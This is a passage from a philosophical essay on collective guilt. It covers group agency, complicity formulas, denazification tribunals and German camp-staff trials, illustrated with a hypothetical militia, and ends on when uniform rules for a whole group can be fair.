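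This is a good objection to calling everybody equally guilty, but it is weaker against someone who says that everybody is guilty of something and distinguishes the murderer from the neighbour who looked away. Victims may also find "liability" an inadequate word, because it can sound like a bill for damage that nobody caused. But a neighbour who could safely have warned the victims is guilty of his own failure to warn them, so we don't need vicarious guilt to describe what he did.

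### Organisations that make their own decisions

Lewis and Jaspers mostly had peoples and societies in mind, but the case for group guilt is stronger for organisations. Peter French argues that a company has a structure for making decisions, including a chart of who reports to whom and rules for when a decision counts as the company's. If the board approves a purchase under those rules, the company has made it for its own reasons, whatever each director privately wanted. A crowd has no such structure, so French treats it as a collection of individuals.

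Christian List and Philip Pettit, in *Group Agency* (2011), add that an organisation can reach a conclusion that none of its members holds. Suppose three officers run a militia, and its rules say that it will burn a village if three conditions hold. The officers vote on each condition separately:

| Officer | The village shelters enemy fighters | Fire would drive them out | The militia would lose few men | Burn the village? |
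|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority on each condition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, under the rules |

A militia might decide to burn a village even though every officer thinks the conditions for burning it are not met. If we could blame only individuals, each officer could say that he had been against it. List and Pettit argue that we need to hold the organisation responsible as well, because otherwise organisations could arrange things so that nobody answers fully for the terrible things they do. They think an organisation is fit to be held responsible if it faces a moral choice, can form a judgement about what is right, and has enough control to act on that judgement.

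A critic can reply that the officers have a poor excuse, because they agreed to rules for burning villages, saw the result of the vote, and gave the order anyway. The case is more convincing if each officer saw only his own ballot, but then somebody designed a system that hid the result from the people who would have objected.

Another reply is that a procedure has no conscience and can't regret the fire. If we punish "the militia", we can only take its money, disband it or punish people. List and Pettit could answer that an organisation can still respond to criticism by changing its rules, which people often demand after a disaster.

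Perhaps we can leave open whether an organisation is literally guilty, since neither French nor List and Pettit claim that its guilt passes to every member. They argue for group responsibility largely because it can differ from the members' responsibility.

### Joint commitments and shared attitudes

Margaret Gilbert's account applies to less formal groups. When two people agree to go for a walk together, each has a reason to complain if the other wanders off without a word. Gilbert's explanation is that they are jointly committed to walking as a body, and neither can cancel the commitment alone. A large group can also be jointly committed to a goal, or to accepting whatever its leaders decide. If it then does something wrong, the group is to blame, and a member can sensibly feel guilt about what "we" did.

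Gilbert's account captures something that Lewis leaves out. A soldier who was on leave during a massacre may feel worse about it than a foreigner does, and that doesn't seem to be a simple mistake. But Gilbert also says that a group's guilt implies nothing about whether a particular member is personally to blame. She thinks people can enter joint commitments under pressure, so the militia's conscripts might be party to one. If they are, being party to a commitment clearly isn't enough to make someone guilty.

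Critics also doubt that a joint commitment gives a group the abilities that blame requires. Smiley, in *From Moral Agency to Collective Wrongs*, grants that groups can't act and intend in the sense that the usual idea of moral responsibility requires. But she says that this idea is distinctly Kantian and that we could use another for groups. She may be right, but a different idea of responsibility would need its own argument before it could justify blaming anybody.

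Larry May comes closest to saying that guilt spreads to people who took no part. In *Sharing Responsibility* (1992), May argues that people who share racist attitudes share responsibility for racist violence, even if they never hurt anyone, because their attitudes help create a climate in which violence is more likely. May compares them to people who take the same reckless risk as someone else but are lucky and cause no accident. May also thinks that people can share responsibility for failing to prevent a harm when they could have organised to do so.

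This seems right about someone who spends years telling his neighbours that the people in the next valley are vermin. It is less convincing about someone who dislikes them but tells nobody, since it is hard to see how a private attitude made the fire more likely. Guilt doesn't come from the group in either case. The man who spoke is at fault for what he said, and would be even if nobody else had said it.

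### Fletcher's case for the guilt of nations

The legal scholar George Fletcher defends the bolder view that a nation can be guilty. His *Liberals and Romantics at War* (2002) contrasts liberals, who think that only individuals can be guilty, with Romantics, who see nations as actors in history. Fletcher thinks that international law reflects the Romantic view more than lawyers admit.

Fletcher gives the example of a German officer who puts on civilian clothes during the occupation of Poland, goes to a bar and kills a Pole in a drunken quarrel. He calls this murder but not a war crime, because the officer acted purely for himself. If the officer had killed the man as part of the army's operations, the army would have been acting too. So, in Fletcher's view, a war crime always involves a group as well as a person.

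Fletcher moves from group action to group guilt with an example from Philip Roth's novel *The Human Stain*. A professor called Coleman Silk asks whether two students who never come to class are "spooks". He means ghosts, but the students turn out to be Black, and the college shuns him as a racist. Fletcher argues that its members acted together, that they acted wrongly, and that they were negligent because any of them could have talked to Silk. The shunning would still be the college's act even if someone working in the library had never heard of the affair.

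But the person in the library in Fletcher's own example was not negligent, so even if the college is guilty, its guilt doesn't reach every member. Lewis could also point out that Fletcher establishes the college's guilt by showing that its members neglected to do something they each could have done.

Fletcher rejects Jaspers's claim that a nation is too vague to be guilty. Germany has laws defining who counts as German, and it lets some ethnic Germans from abroad immigrate and become citizens. This shows that Germany can decide whom to admit, but not that everyone it admits has taken part in a decision, since the law includes newborn babies.

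The most original part of Fletcher's argument is that a nation's guilt should make us blame individuals *less*. He distinguishes the sum of the members' guilt from guilt that attaches to the nation and not to its members. Only the second kind could reduce an individual's share. Fletcher starts with Stashchinsky, a KGB agent who carried out assassinations in Germany. A German court treated him as an accessory because the KGB had been the dominant party. Fletcher admits that the comparison with a nation is imperfect, because a nation doesn't give its citizens orders as the KGB did its agent, and is more like a jazz band that expresses itself through its drummer.

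Fletcher also argues that someone who feels an impulse to do wrong can usually correct it by noticing that other people disapprove. That is much harder in a society where teachers, priests and politicians all preach hatred. He thinks such a society has betrayed its members and bears some of the guilt for their crimes, and that a court should have taken this into account even when sentencing Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps.

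A man who never hears a dissenting voice may deserve less blame because he is less able to see reasons against what he did. This is true whether or not his nation is guilty. The argument also applies more to a nineteen-year-old guard than to Eichmann, who helped to run the system that silenced the dissenters. And if particular teachers and politicians spread the hatred, we can blame them individually.

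Fletcher sees a danger in his own view. A nation includes people not yet born, so if the nation is guilty, its guilt seems to pass to the next generation. He compares this with original sin, and quotes Ezekiel's rejection of the proverb that fathers eat sour grapes and their children's teeth are set on edge. In defence of inherited guilt, he notes that a new government takes over the old one's debts, and that Japan's constitution still renounces war. But these are examples of inherited liability, and a Japanese child lives under that constitution, and may one day pay taxes towards old debts, without being guilty of anything.

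### The militia and its people

The militia had officers, orders and a plan, so it probably counts as an agent on French's account, and it is reasonable to call it guilty. The 20 conscripts, who knew nothing, are still not guilty on any of these views. The other 80 are guilty because they knowingly took part.

Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, explains why individual guilt for collective wrongs needs its own principle. The wrong of a genocide seems to be more than the sum of its murders, and perhaps no single contributor is guilty of the whole. Christopher Kutz holds that people are accountable for what others do if they intentionally take part in it, even if their own part made no difference. Lawson starts from this principle but thinks it needs expanding. Under Kutz's principle, a supply man who loaded flour for an attack on a village can't excuse himself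 by saying that the village would have burned without him. A conscript who peeled potatoes without knowing about the plan did not intentionally take part in the attack.

An outsider can reach this verdict on all 100 men without deciding whether the militia is a moral agent. So the case against each man doesn't depend on the claim that the militia is guilty, though that claim may matter for whether the militia should disband or hand over its money.

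The people, by contrast, has 10,000 members who have never met, voted or agreed on a way of making decisions, so French would have no organisation to blame and Gilbert would have trouble finding a joint commitment. If the people had a government that ordered the fire, that government could be guilty, and its citizens might have to pay. They would pay as citizens, so a member of the same people living under another government would owe nothing.

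Someone born into a people also did nothing to join it, so the reason he belongs can't show whether he is guilty. A volunteer, by contrast, chose to join the militia, so it makes sense to ask what he knew about it at the time, and his reasons for joining may bear on his guilt.

Some of the other 9,900 may still be guilty. Suppose 50 of them gave the militia fuel, knowing what it was for, and 400 spent years calling the villagers vermin. The 50 helped to burn the village, and May would say the 400 share responsibility for it. There is no charge against the remaining 9,450 people, many of them children.

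In *Moral responsibility for collective crime*, the political theorist Nenad Dimitrijevic argues that even group members who did nothing wrong have another kind of moral responsibility, a duty to the victims. He is concerned with crimes that many members of a group commit in the name of all its members, with wide support, against people they target as members of another group. His examples are Nazi Germany and Serbia under Slobodan Milošević. He excludes the Soviet Union under Stalin, where the regime relied on fear and almost anyone could be a victim. In his view, if people who did nothing wrong say that everyone should forget the past and move on, they imply that what others did in their name doesn't matter.

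A person may acquire a duty to speak when a stranger claims to act for her, although the obvious objection is that such a claim can't create duties. If the militia says that it burned the village on behalf of the whole people, the villagers may reasonably want to know whether the people's other members agree, and only those members can tell them. A member who disagrees would lose little by saying so. This gives her a reason to speak, and perhaps a duty if the villagers are still afraid. Any such duty would come from what happened, not from guilt, and if she ignored it she would be at fault only for her own silence.

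### Experiments on blaming whole groups

People selectively blame whole groups for what a few members did. For *Interventions Highlighting Hypocrisy Reduce Collective Blame of Muslims for Individual Acts* (2018), Bruneau, Kteily and Falk first surveyed 193 non-Muslim Americans in the weeks after the November 2015 attacks in Paris, which killed 130 people. They asked how responsible "Muslims in general" were. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average answer was about 36, but answers varied widely. People who blamed Muslims more tended to be more prejudiced against them, with a correlation of 0.73. The survey can't show whether blame leads to prejudice or the reverse.

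The researchers then looked for a way to reduce the blame. In a study of 1,765 people, they showed different groups one of eight short videos, while another group saw none. Only one video clearly worked, an interview in which a Muslim American woman said that people blame all Muslims for terrorism but don't blame all Christians for Christian extremists. Those who watched it gave an average answer of 21, compared with 30 for those who saw no video. A ninth video, in which a woman born in Syria attacked Muslims as backward and violent, raised the average to 40. The researchers repeated the comparison with 582 new people and got almost identical results.

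To find out whether the charge of inconsistency was what worked, they replaced the video with a series of questions. Participants rated their own responsibility, and that of white Americans, for murders by white extremists such as Dylann Roof, who killed nine Black churchgoers in 2015. The average was about 10 in both cases. They then rated individual Muslims, such as Ahmad, a bank teller in Jordan, and finally Muslims in general:

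| Participants | Average blame of Muslims in general |
|---|---|
| Answered no questions beforehand | 35 |
| Rated themselves and white Americans first | 18 |
| Guessed figures about Muslim and refugee violence, then saw the true ones | 37 |

On average, people guessed that Muslims had committed 39% of recent terror attacks in Europe. After the researchers told them that the true share was under 2%, they surprisingly still blamed Muslims as much as other participants did. Perhaps their blame had never depended on the number. But Bruneau and colleagues warn that people may become defensive when someone corrects them, so presenting the figures more gently might have worked better.

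In another experiment, with 585 people, the questions reduced the average from 34 to 12. They reduced prejudice much less, from 38 to 33 on a similar scale. The researchers measured all this immediately afterwards, but a later study suggests the effect can last. *A collective blame hypocrisy intervention* (Bruneau, Kteily and Urbiola, 2020) found that Spanish participants still blamed Muslims less a month and a year later. The effect was larger among people who care about being consistent.

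It isn't clear what people mean when they give "Muslims in general" a score of 36. They might think that every Muslim is a little guilty, that some Muslims are very guilty, or that Muslim organisations should have done more to prevent the attacks. In the experiment that produced the table's figures, people who answered the questions gave Ahmad an average of 9, about half of what they then gave Muslims in general. This suggests they did not think all the group's blame passed to him. The researchers didn't ask the comparison group about Ahmad, so we can't tell whether people would normally make the same distinction.

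The experiments also can't show which standard is correct. Someone who notices that they blame Muslims but not white people could become consistent by blaming white people more. They would treat the two groups equally, but they would still need a reason to blame a bank teller in Jordan for a bombing in Brussels.

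## Degrees of guilt among members of one organisation

The 80 militiamen who knew about the plan are all guilty, but few people would blame the man who loaded flour as much as the man who ordered the fire. At least five things can make one member guiltier than another:

- Contribution: how much he did, and how much depended on it.
- Knowledge: whether he knew what the militia was going to do, and that it was wrong.
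- Intention: whether he wanted the village to burn or only went along.
- Freedom to refuse: whether anyone forced him.
- Difficulty: how hard it would have been for him to act well, even if nobody forced him.

In the militia, the men who did the worst things were mostly also the most willing and the least coerced. The officers thought of the fire, wanted it, and ordered it without being forced to. But if one man does something terrible under threat and another does something minor with great enthusiasm, it is much less clear who is worse.

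### Combining the factors

Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, offer a formula for how much to blame someone for complicity, meaning a contribution to a wrong that other people carry out. A man who sets a fire himself is a principal and not merely complicit, so the formula suits the militia's supply men better. An online summary, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives it in this form:

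blame = (responsibility × badness of the wrong × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility depends on whether the person acted voluntarily, knew he was contributing, and knew that what he was contributing to was wrong. If any of these is entirely missing, he bears no responsibility and no blame. The conscripts therefore bear neither, unless they could and should have found out about the plan. Lepora and Goodin treat being able and obliged to find out like actual knowledge.

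Suppose the badness of the fire is 10. Two supply men work without enthusiasm. One loads flour, a contribution of 0.2, so his blame is 1 × 10 × 0.2 = 2. The other loads fuel, a contribution of 0.5, so his blame is 5. A third man loads only flour, but he has hated the villagers for years and is delighted to help. If his shared purpose is worth 4, his blame is 2 + 4 = 6, more than that of the man who loaded the fuel, but if it is worth 2, his blame is only 4. The formula doesn't determine how much shared purpose should count relative to contribution.

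Multiplying the badness of an act by the person's responsibility for it explains how the man who does the worst thing can be less to blame than someone else. In an example from Lepora and Goodin, Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots a woman, and he shoots her. Jim's act is worse because he killed someone, but Sam is more to blame because he acted freely. An officer who threatens a man's family to make him set a fire is likewise guiltier than the man who sets it.

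A person's contribution also depends partly on luck in how their actions turn out. In *Inclusive Blameworthiness and the Wrongfulness of Causing Harm*, Tiffany (2023) notes that we tend to blame a killer more because the victim died, and that this conflicts with a strong intuition about luck.

### How hard it was to act well

Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, build on the view that control is responsiveness to reasons. People can be better or worse at recognising reasons and acting on them, so they can also be responsible to different degrees.

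Coates and Swenson give the example of two friends who promise to collect you from the airport and don't come. Marcia has been depressed and had trouble getting off the couch. Thomas was watching a favourite film. Either of them would have got up for a million dollars, so both had some control. But only something that drastic, or a fire in the building, would have moved Marcia, whereas Thomas might have come if something duller had been on television. Coates and Swenson measure difficulty by how different things would have had to be before the person acted well. Things would have had to be very different for Marcia, so she is less to blame than Thomas.

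People also differ in how well they recognise reasons. Alexandra, 14, and Davis, 37, each rob a shop. Both would have stopped if they had noticed a security camera, but Alexandra is less able to appreciate the moral reasons against robbery. Coates and Swenson think this makes her less responsible.

The view that people are more to blame when it would have taken less to make them act differently seems to have an awkward result for a militia. One guard would have gone home if it had rained, while another, a fanatic, would have stayed through an earthquake. It would have taken much less to make the half-hearted guard leave, so on this view he seems to be more to blame than the fanatic.

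Coates and Swenson consider a similar objection about racists who can't see any reason to treat people equally. They reply that responsibility depends partly on a person's history. A racist who dulled his own conscience by repeatedly choosing to think hateful thoughts, while he could still see what was wrong with them, is not much less responsible. If his society dulled it for him, he is somewhat less responsible. They accept that a racist in the American South before the Civil War was less to blame than a racist is today, though still to blame. This answers the objection for a fanatic who made himself one, but it partly excuses a fanatic whose parents made him one.

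Nelkin (2016), in *Difficulty and Degrees of Moral Praiseworthiness and Blameworthiness*, agrees that difficulty affects blame, but argues that even a very fine measure of how well someone responds to reasons can't capture this effect. Nelkin also counts the sacrifice that acting well would require, which matters a great deal in an army. A soldier ordered to burn a village may see every reason against it and be capable of acting on reasons, but he is less to blame if his commander would shoot him for refusing.

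Hartford (2022), in *Difficulty & quality of will*, argues that difficulty and sacrifice reduce blame only when they make us doubt that the person cared too little about others. In the film *Force Majeure*, Tomas runs from an avalanche and leaves his wife and young children behind. A waiter who ran would have faced the same danger, but he owed the family much less, so running would not show that he lacked basic decency. Tomas's wife can reasonably think that his running showed too little concern for his family.

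Suppose a commander orders his men to burn a village and threatens to shoot anyone who refuses, and one of the men would gladly have burned it anyway. If the sacrifice required to refuse reduces blame in itself, he deserves some allowance, since he would have been shot for refusing. On Hartford's view he deserves none, because the threat gives us no reason to doubt that he wanted to hurt the villagers. Hartford's answer seems right here, but a court would struggle to apply it, since everyone who heard the threat would claim to have obeyed because of it.

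Hartford also asks why a person finds it hard to give up a prejudice. Felix grows up in nineteenth-century England, where the law, the churches and all respectable people condemn homosexuality, and he comes to believe that gay people deserve punishment. Sammy, who lives in America today and knows about gay rights, believes the same because gay people disgust him. Both would find it very hard to change their minds, but only Felix has an excuse, because his surroundings produced his attitude, while Sammy's own malice keeps him from reconsidering. In the militia, a boy taken at six resembles Felix, while a volunteer who traded with the village for years and talked himself into hating it is more like Sammy.

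Such excuses are rarely complete. Hartford describes Beyers Naudé, who became a radical opponent of apartheid although his father had helped found an Afrikaner supremacist organisation. So people can escape an upbringing like his. But we admire Naudé much more than someone who opposes apartheid today, which would make little sense if escaping had been easy.

### One mark for a hundred men

Suppose somebody has weighed all this and can mark each militiaman's guilt out of 10:

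| Role | Men | Mark each man deserves | Error if everyone gets 4.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the orders | 5 | 10 | 5.75 too low |
| Set the fires | 20 | 8 | 3.75 too low |
| Guarded the roads | 25 | 5 | 0.75 too low |
| Did supply work | 30 | 3 | 1.25 too high |
| Conscripts | 20 | 0 | 4.25 too high |

The marks add up to 425, so the average is 4.25, which is not the mark any of the men deserves. If an outsider gives everyone 4.25, the mark is wrong by 2.45 points on average. Fifty men get more blame than they deserve, including 20 who deserve none, and the other 50 get less than they deserve. The officers get less than half the blame they deserve, which fits Arendt's worry that blaming everyone shelters the culprits.

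A different uniform mark wouldn't reduce the average error. Every mark from 3 to 5 is off by 2.45 points on average, and marks outside that range are off by more.

This calculation treats a point of undeserved blame as no worse than a point of missing blame, but most people think that blaming the innocent is worse. Raising everyone's mark from 0 to 1 adds a point of undeserved blame for each of 20 men and removes a point of missing blame for each of the other 80. So if a point of undeserved blame is more than four times as bad as a point of missing blame, the best uniform mark is 0, and the officers receive no blame.

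The marks are invented, and in using them we assume that guilt fits on a single scale, though Feinberg doubted that different contributions have a common measure. We also assume that the gap between 3 and 5 is as big as the gap between 8 and 10, and that all the men with the same job are equally guilty. The last assumption is especially doubtful, since one guard may have driven families back towards the fire while another looked away and let them pass. Marking men by job still gives everyone in each of the five jobs the same verdict, though that is probably better than one verdict for all the members. We don't need numbers to know that if two members differ in guilt, the same mark must be wrong for at least one of them.

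### The Nuremberg ruling on organisations

After the Second World War, courts and officials had to judge degrees of guilt among members of Nazi organisations. The International Military Tribunal at Nuremberg, which tried the leading Nazis, also decided in 1946 which Nazi organisations to declare criminal. Later courts could then convict members of a "crime of membership", and a member could not dispute that the organisation was criminal. The occupying powers' law allowed the death penalty for this crime.

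According to the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Trial of Ulrich Greifelt and Others* (1949), the judges warned that the new procedure for declaring organisations criminal could produce great injustice, and held that "criminal guilt is personal, and that mass punishment should be avoided". They declared the SS criminal, but limited the declaration to members who had joined or stayed knowing of its crimes, or who had personally taken part in them. They excluded men the state had drafted without giving them a choice, unless those men had committed crimes themselves. They also excluded anyone who had left before September 1939, because they based the declaration on crimes connected with the war.

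Under these rules, the militia's 20 conscripts would not be guilty of membership, because they neither chose to join nor knew the plan, and either fact would be enough to clear them. A conscript who knew the plan but took no part in it would also be cleared. A volunteer who did supply work would be guilty of membership.

The exceptions don't cover every member. Suppose a volunteer learned about the crimes only after joining, and the organisation shot deserters. Because he had volunteered and had stayed after learning of the crimes, he would have needed another defence, such as duress.

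The tribunal also left open who had to prove what a member knew. A court could presume that a member knew unless he showed otherwise, as the denazification courts in the American zone later did. Or it could require the prosecution to prove his knowledge, which the United Nations War Crimes Commission thought the tribunal's wording favoured. Ignorance is hard to prove, so a member who really didn't know could easily lose his case under such a presumption. Most courts inferred what a man knew from his rank and duties.

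The judges recommended that nobody be sentenced to more than ten years for membership, the maximum under the American zone's denazification law. They evidently regarded membership as a smaller offence than the crimes a member might have committed himself. An American court tried Nazi doctors for experiments on prisoners and also convicted ten of them of membership. Nine had been personally involved in crimes, and the court convicted the tenth because he had stayed in the SS voluntarily while knowing what it was doing.

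### Denazification in the American zone

Denazification, the Allied programme for removing Nazis from positions of influence, had to deal with millions of people. In the American zone it began with questionnaires about their political pasts. OMGUS's *Denazification (Cumulative Review)* (1948), a report by the American military government, explains that a 1945 directive used 1 May 1937 as the dividing line between active party members, who had joined earlier, and nominal ones. Officials had to remove active members from important posts but had discretion about nominal ones. The joining date was easy to check, but a teacher who joined in April 1937 because his headmaster insisted was not obviously guiltier than an enthusiast who joined that June.

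A law of March 1946 replaced these administrative decisions with trials before German tribunals. Every adult had to register and fill in a form. Tribunal members were supposed to know the area and to be known opponents of Nazism. They sorted people into five categories. John McCloy, then the US High Commissioner for Germany, gave the numbers up to September 1950 in *The Present Status of Denazification* (1950).

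| Category | Who belonged in it | Main penalty | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major offenders | Leading Nazis and people responsible for serious violence | Two to ten years in a labour camp | 1,698 |
| Offenders | Activists, militarists and profiteers | Up to five years in a labour camp, or special work | 22,598 |
| Lesser offenders | Mostly offenders who merited milder treatment | Probation, usually for two to three years, with only ordinary labour allowed | 106,995 |
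| Followers | Members who did little more than pay their dues | A fine | 487,996 |
| Exonerated | Members who actively resisted and suffered for it | None | 18,571 |

More than 13 million people registered, and almost 3.7 million had a case to answer. Prosecutors amnestied nearly 2.5 million of these, largely under rules for people who were young, poor or disabled and had not been prominent. Tribunals amnestied another 320,713, and placed only about 2.5% of the people they tried in the two most serious categories. German History in Documents and Images' *Analysis of Denazification Categories in the Western Occupation Zones* gives a figure of 0.1% for the French zone, but warns that the zones' procedures and records differed too much for a reliable comparison.

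At first the law required prosecutors to charge people by rank and organisation, regardless of the evidence. By March 1947, according to OMGUS figures, tribunals had dealt with about 59,400 people charged as offenders. They classed only about 4,300 as offenders or in the category above, and about 29,800 as followers. These figures could mean that rank was a poor guide to what people had done, or that the tribunals were too lenient with their neighbours.

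Some critics thought the programme caught far too many people. *Clays Entnazifizierungsberater 1946/47* recounts that Dorn, an American official who later became General Lucius Clay's adviser on denazification, had urged the law's drafters to leave out mere followers. Under the original law, even a rank-and-file party member could do only ordinary labour until a tribunal decided in his favour. Internment was worse, and in March 1947 all but 262 of the 50,747 people in the zone's camps for suspected Nazis were still waiting for a trial or a final result.

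Other critics complained that the tribunals punished little Nazis and let big ones go. This happened partly because followers pressed for early trials to get their jobs back, while serious offenders had good reason to wait. According to an essay published by AICGS (2011), an American institute for German studies, by late 1947 tribunals were classifying people in the second-highest category as followers, often without even fining them. The essay calls this leniency the "mercy of late denazification". Lesser offenders who had already received heavier penalties understandably resented it. Two men with identical records could get different grades because one had his hearing a year later, which no theory of guilt would justify.

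McCloy admitted that delay had helped many major Nazis, but thought the complaint about big and little Nazis was only partly true. The big Nazi might be a factory owner who gave the party large sums and urged his workers to join, but treated them well and persecuted nobody. The little one might be a cobbler who had denounced his neighbours to the Gestapo, the secret police. When the two came before a tribunal of local people, the cobbler got the heavier penalty.

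McCloy was defending a programme that his own government had started, but the example is a good one because the factors conflict. The owner may have contributed more, since his money supported the party that people like the cobbler depended on. But the cobbler intended to harm particular people and knew exactly what would happen to them. The neighbours had seen only what the cobbler did, so their verdict reflected what they knew as well as any considered view about who was worse.

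### Service in a camp

For decades, West German courts generally required proof that a defendant had helped with particular killings. Fritz Bauer, the chief prosecutor of the state of Hesse, argued in the 1960s that the murders at Auschwitz were a single crime, and that anyone who knowingly helped run the camp had a part in it. The Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest criminal court, rejected this reasoning in 1969. Many people who had worked in the camps never faced trial.

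A Munich court took a different approach in 2011, and other courts followed it:

| Defendant | Work | Convicted of helping to murder | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Demjanjuk, 2011 | Guard at Sobibor | About 28,000 people | Five years |
| Oskar Groening, 2015 | Handled prisoners' money and guarded luggage at Auschwitz | 300,000 people | Four years |
| Irmgard Furchner, 2022 | Secretary to the commandant at Stutthof | More than 10,000 people | Two years, suspended |

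Demjanjuk died before the courts decided his appeal, so his conviction never became final. The Federal Court of Justice upheld Groening's conviction in 2016 and Furchner's in 2024.

The court concluded that Demjanjuk had helped with the murders committed at Sobibor while he served there, because the camp existed to kill people and its guards kept the victims from escaping. The prosecutors did not have to show that he had pushed any particular person into a gas chamber. An Israeli court had sentenced him to death in 1988 after survivors identified him as a notorious guard at Treblinka, another camp. Israel's Supreme Court overturned that conviction in 1993, when new evidence suggested that the guard was someone else.

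The charge in these cases was helping to commit murder, which in German law requires both actual help and knowledge of the crime. This can look like guilt by membership because the prosecutor proves mainly that the defendant worked in a certain place at a certain time. But Furchner was a civilian employee, so she could not have been guilty of belonging to the SS. An SS clerk who spent the war in a Hamburg office and knew about the camps might have committed the Nuremberg crime of membership, but belonging to the same organisation as the men who ran Sobibor would not make him guilty of helping with the murders there.

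In principle, then, the guilt is for a shared act, but in practice that depends on how readily courts infer help from a job. A guard at a death camp plainly helped. The case of Furchner, a secretary who handled the commandant's letters, is less obvious. Her defence argued that this was ordinary office work. The Federal Court of Justice answered that such work is no longer neutral when the person doing it knows that it serves a crime. The trial court had not believed that she hadn't noticed the killings. If a court convicted a gardener who had only planted flowers outside the camp office, without asking how that helped anyone to kill, it would be punishing him for being there.

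Applied to the militia, this reasoning has the same result as Kutz's principle: it would convict the supply men but not the conscripts.

The sentences show that a person can help with a murder without being fully to blame for it. Groening's crime had over ten times as many victims as Demjanjuk's, but he got a shorter sentence. Furchner was only 18 or 19 at the time of her crime, so a juvenile court tried her. Each helped with the whole of an enormous crime but was far less guilty than the people who planned it.

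All three were also very old when they were tried, and many of their superiors had died without facing trial. Delay had helped serious offenders in 1947, but here it meant that courts judged junior staff who lived into their nineties by a stricter rule than officers had faced in the 1960s. Furchner could fairly complain that guiltier people had escaped, but that complaint concerns how the courts treated her superiors and doesn't make her any less guilty of what she did.

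## When one rule for a whole group can be fair

Courts tried Demjanjuk, Groening and Furchner separately and looked closely at what each had done. Most public decisions don't examine individuals this way. In most countries a seventeen-year-old can't vote, however closely she follows politics, and nobody offers her a hearing. The voting age is a uniform judgement, meaning that it treats every member of a group the same despite their differences, and few people call it prejudice.

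People make uniform judgements for different purposes:

- Allocating: a council gives its empty flats to whoever applied first.
- Preventing harm: many countries stop airline pilots from flying at 65, though some pilots of 66 are fitter than some of 40.
- Condemning: an outsider calls everyone in the militia guilty.

Whether the case for uniformity weakens as we go down the list depends on what makes general rules worth having.

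### Schauer's rules and Aristotle's exceptions

Schauer treats a rule as a generalisation that people follow even in cases it doesn't fit. His example in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) is a restaurant that bans dogs because they annoy the diners. The ban keeps out a quiet terrier but not a screaming child. The owner could instead tell the waiters to turn away anyone or anything likely to annoy the diners, and when they judged well, they would make fewer mistakes than if they followed the ban.

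Schauer still sees many advantages in the rule. People can plan around it, because dog owners know before leaving home that the restaurant won't let their dogs in. It is also easy to apply, since a waiter only has to recognise a dog. And it limits the harm officials do when their judgement is poor. A waiter allowed to ignore the rule when it gives a bad result will also ignore it when he wrongly thinks it does, perhaps because he likes the look of the owner.

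Aristotle argued in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that laws have to be general, but that some matters are too varied for any general statement to be right in every case. Equity, as he described it, means correcting the law where it doesn't fit by deciding the case as the lawmaker would have. He thought a ruling should fit the facts, just as the soft lead strip that builders on Lesbos measured with bent to the shape of the stone.

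If officials may correct every misfit they think they see, the rule becomes only advice and loses most of the advantages Schauer describes. But equity needn't go that far. The restaurant can add "except guide dogs" to its sign. A waiter can recognise a guide dog almost as easily as a dog, and the owner would surely have made the exception if anyone had mentioned it. Exceptions are harder when they require real judgement, or when people disagree about whether the rule fits badly.

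### Ten errors against fifteen

Suppose 100 people apply for something, and a rule gives the wrong answer for 10 of them. Judges who look at each case get 15 wrong. If we count only errors, the rule is better, and it also saves the cost of 100 hearings.

But the rule gets the same kind of person wrong every time. Suppose the same 100 people apply on five occasions, and that the judges' errors are random:

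| After five rounds | Rule | Judges |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions in total | 50 | 75 |
| People who never got a wrong decision | 90 | About 44 |
| People who got a wrong decision every time | 10 | Almost certainly none |

The same ten people lose every time under the rule, while the judges' mistakes are spread more widely. Most people suffer at least one of those mistakes, but the chance that any one person suffers five is about 1 in 13,000.

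How bad this is depends on how the harm adds up. If five wrong refusals are exactly five times as bad as one, the rule still does less harm. But it is probably much worse for one person to be turned away by every employer than for five people to lose one job each. If the harm grows with the square of the number of errors, so that five are 25 times as bad as one, the rule does 10 × 25 = 250 units of harm and the judges do about 120.

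This assumes that the judges' errors are random. If the judges all share a prejudice, they may misjudge the same 15 people every time, which is worse than the rule in every respect. Someone who expects officials to be prejudiced therefore has a reason to prefer rules, even fairly crude ones.

We could also keep the rule and hear only the people who ask for an exception. Suppose all 10 misfits ask, along with 10 others who have no good claim. The judges hear 20 cases and get 15% of them wrong, which is 3 errors instead of 10. If everybody asks, the judges again hear 100 cases and make 15 errors. On these figures, allowing exceptions reduces errors as long as no more than 66 people ask.

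The figures don't distinguish between rejecting a qualified applicant and admitting an unqualified one. If the applicants are pilots, admitting one who is unfit to fly could do more harm than rejecting many who are fit.

### Whether the purpose matters

When a council gives a flat to whoever applied first, it isn't judging anyone's merits. A family that misses out may need the flat more, but nobody has accused it of anything, and it can move up the list for the next flat.

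Rules for preventing harm can be just as easy to defend as rules for allocating things. Hospitals make every surgeon scrub before an operation, including those whose hands are already clean. But a government could also prevent some crime by locking up all young men on Saturday nights, and almost nobody would accept that. Whether a rule allocates something or prevents harm matters less than how heavy its burden is, how much it achieves, and whether the burden keeps falling on the same people. Age limits do well by the last standard, because everyone who is old enough to vote was once too young. Rules based on sex or nationality do worse, because most people never change either.

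The case for treating everyone in a group alike fails when we condemn people. Low cost and predictability are good reasons for having a voting age, but neither they nor a low error rate can make it true that a particular conscript burned a village.

### Girls' teams and individual exceptions

In *West Virginia v. B. P. J.* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a rule that both allocates places and aims to prevent harm. West Virginia and Idaho limit female school and college sports teams to biological females. The majority describes B. P. J., the student who sued West Virginia, as a biological male who identifies as female, while the dissent describes B. P. J. as a transgender girl. B. P. J. took puberty blockers and later hormones, and by the dissent's account never went through male puberty.

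All nine justices rejected B. P. J.'s claim under Title IX, the federal law against sex discrimination in education. They split six to three over the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which allows a state to classify people by sex only if the classification is "substantially related" to an important aim. Both sides accepted that safety and fair competition are important, and that males generally have a physical advantage in sport. B. P. J. argued that neither aim justified excluding athletes who had taken the drugs and never gone through male puberty.

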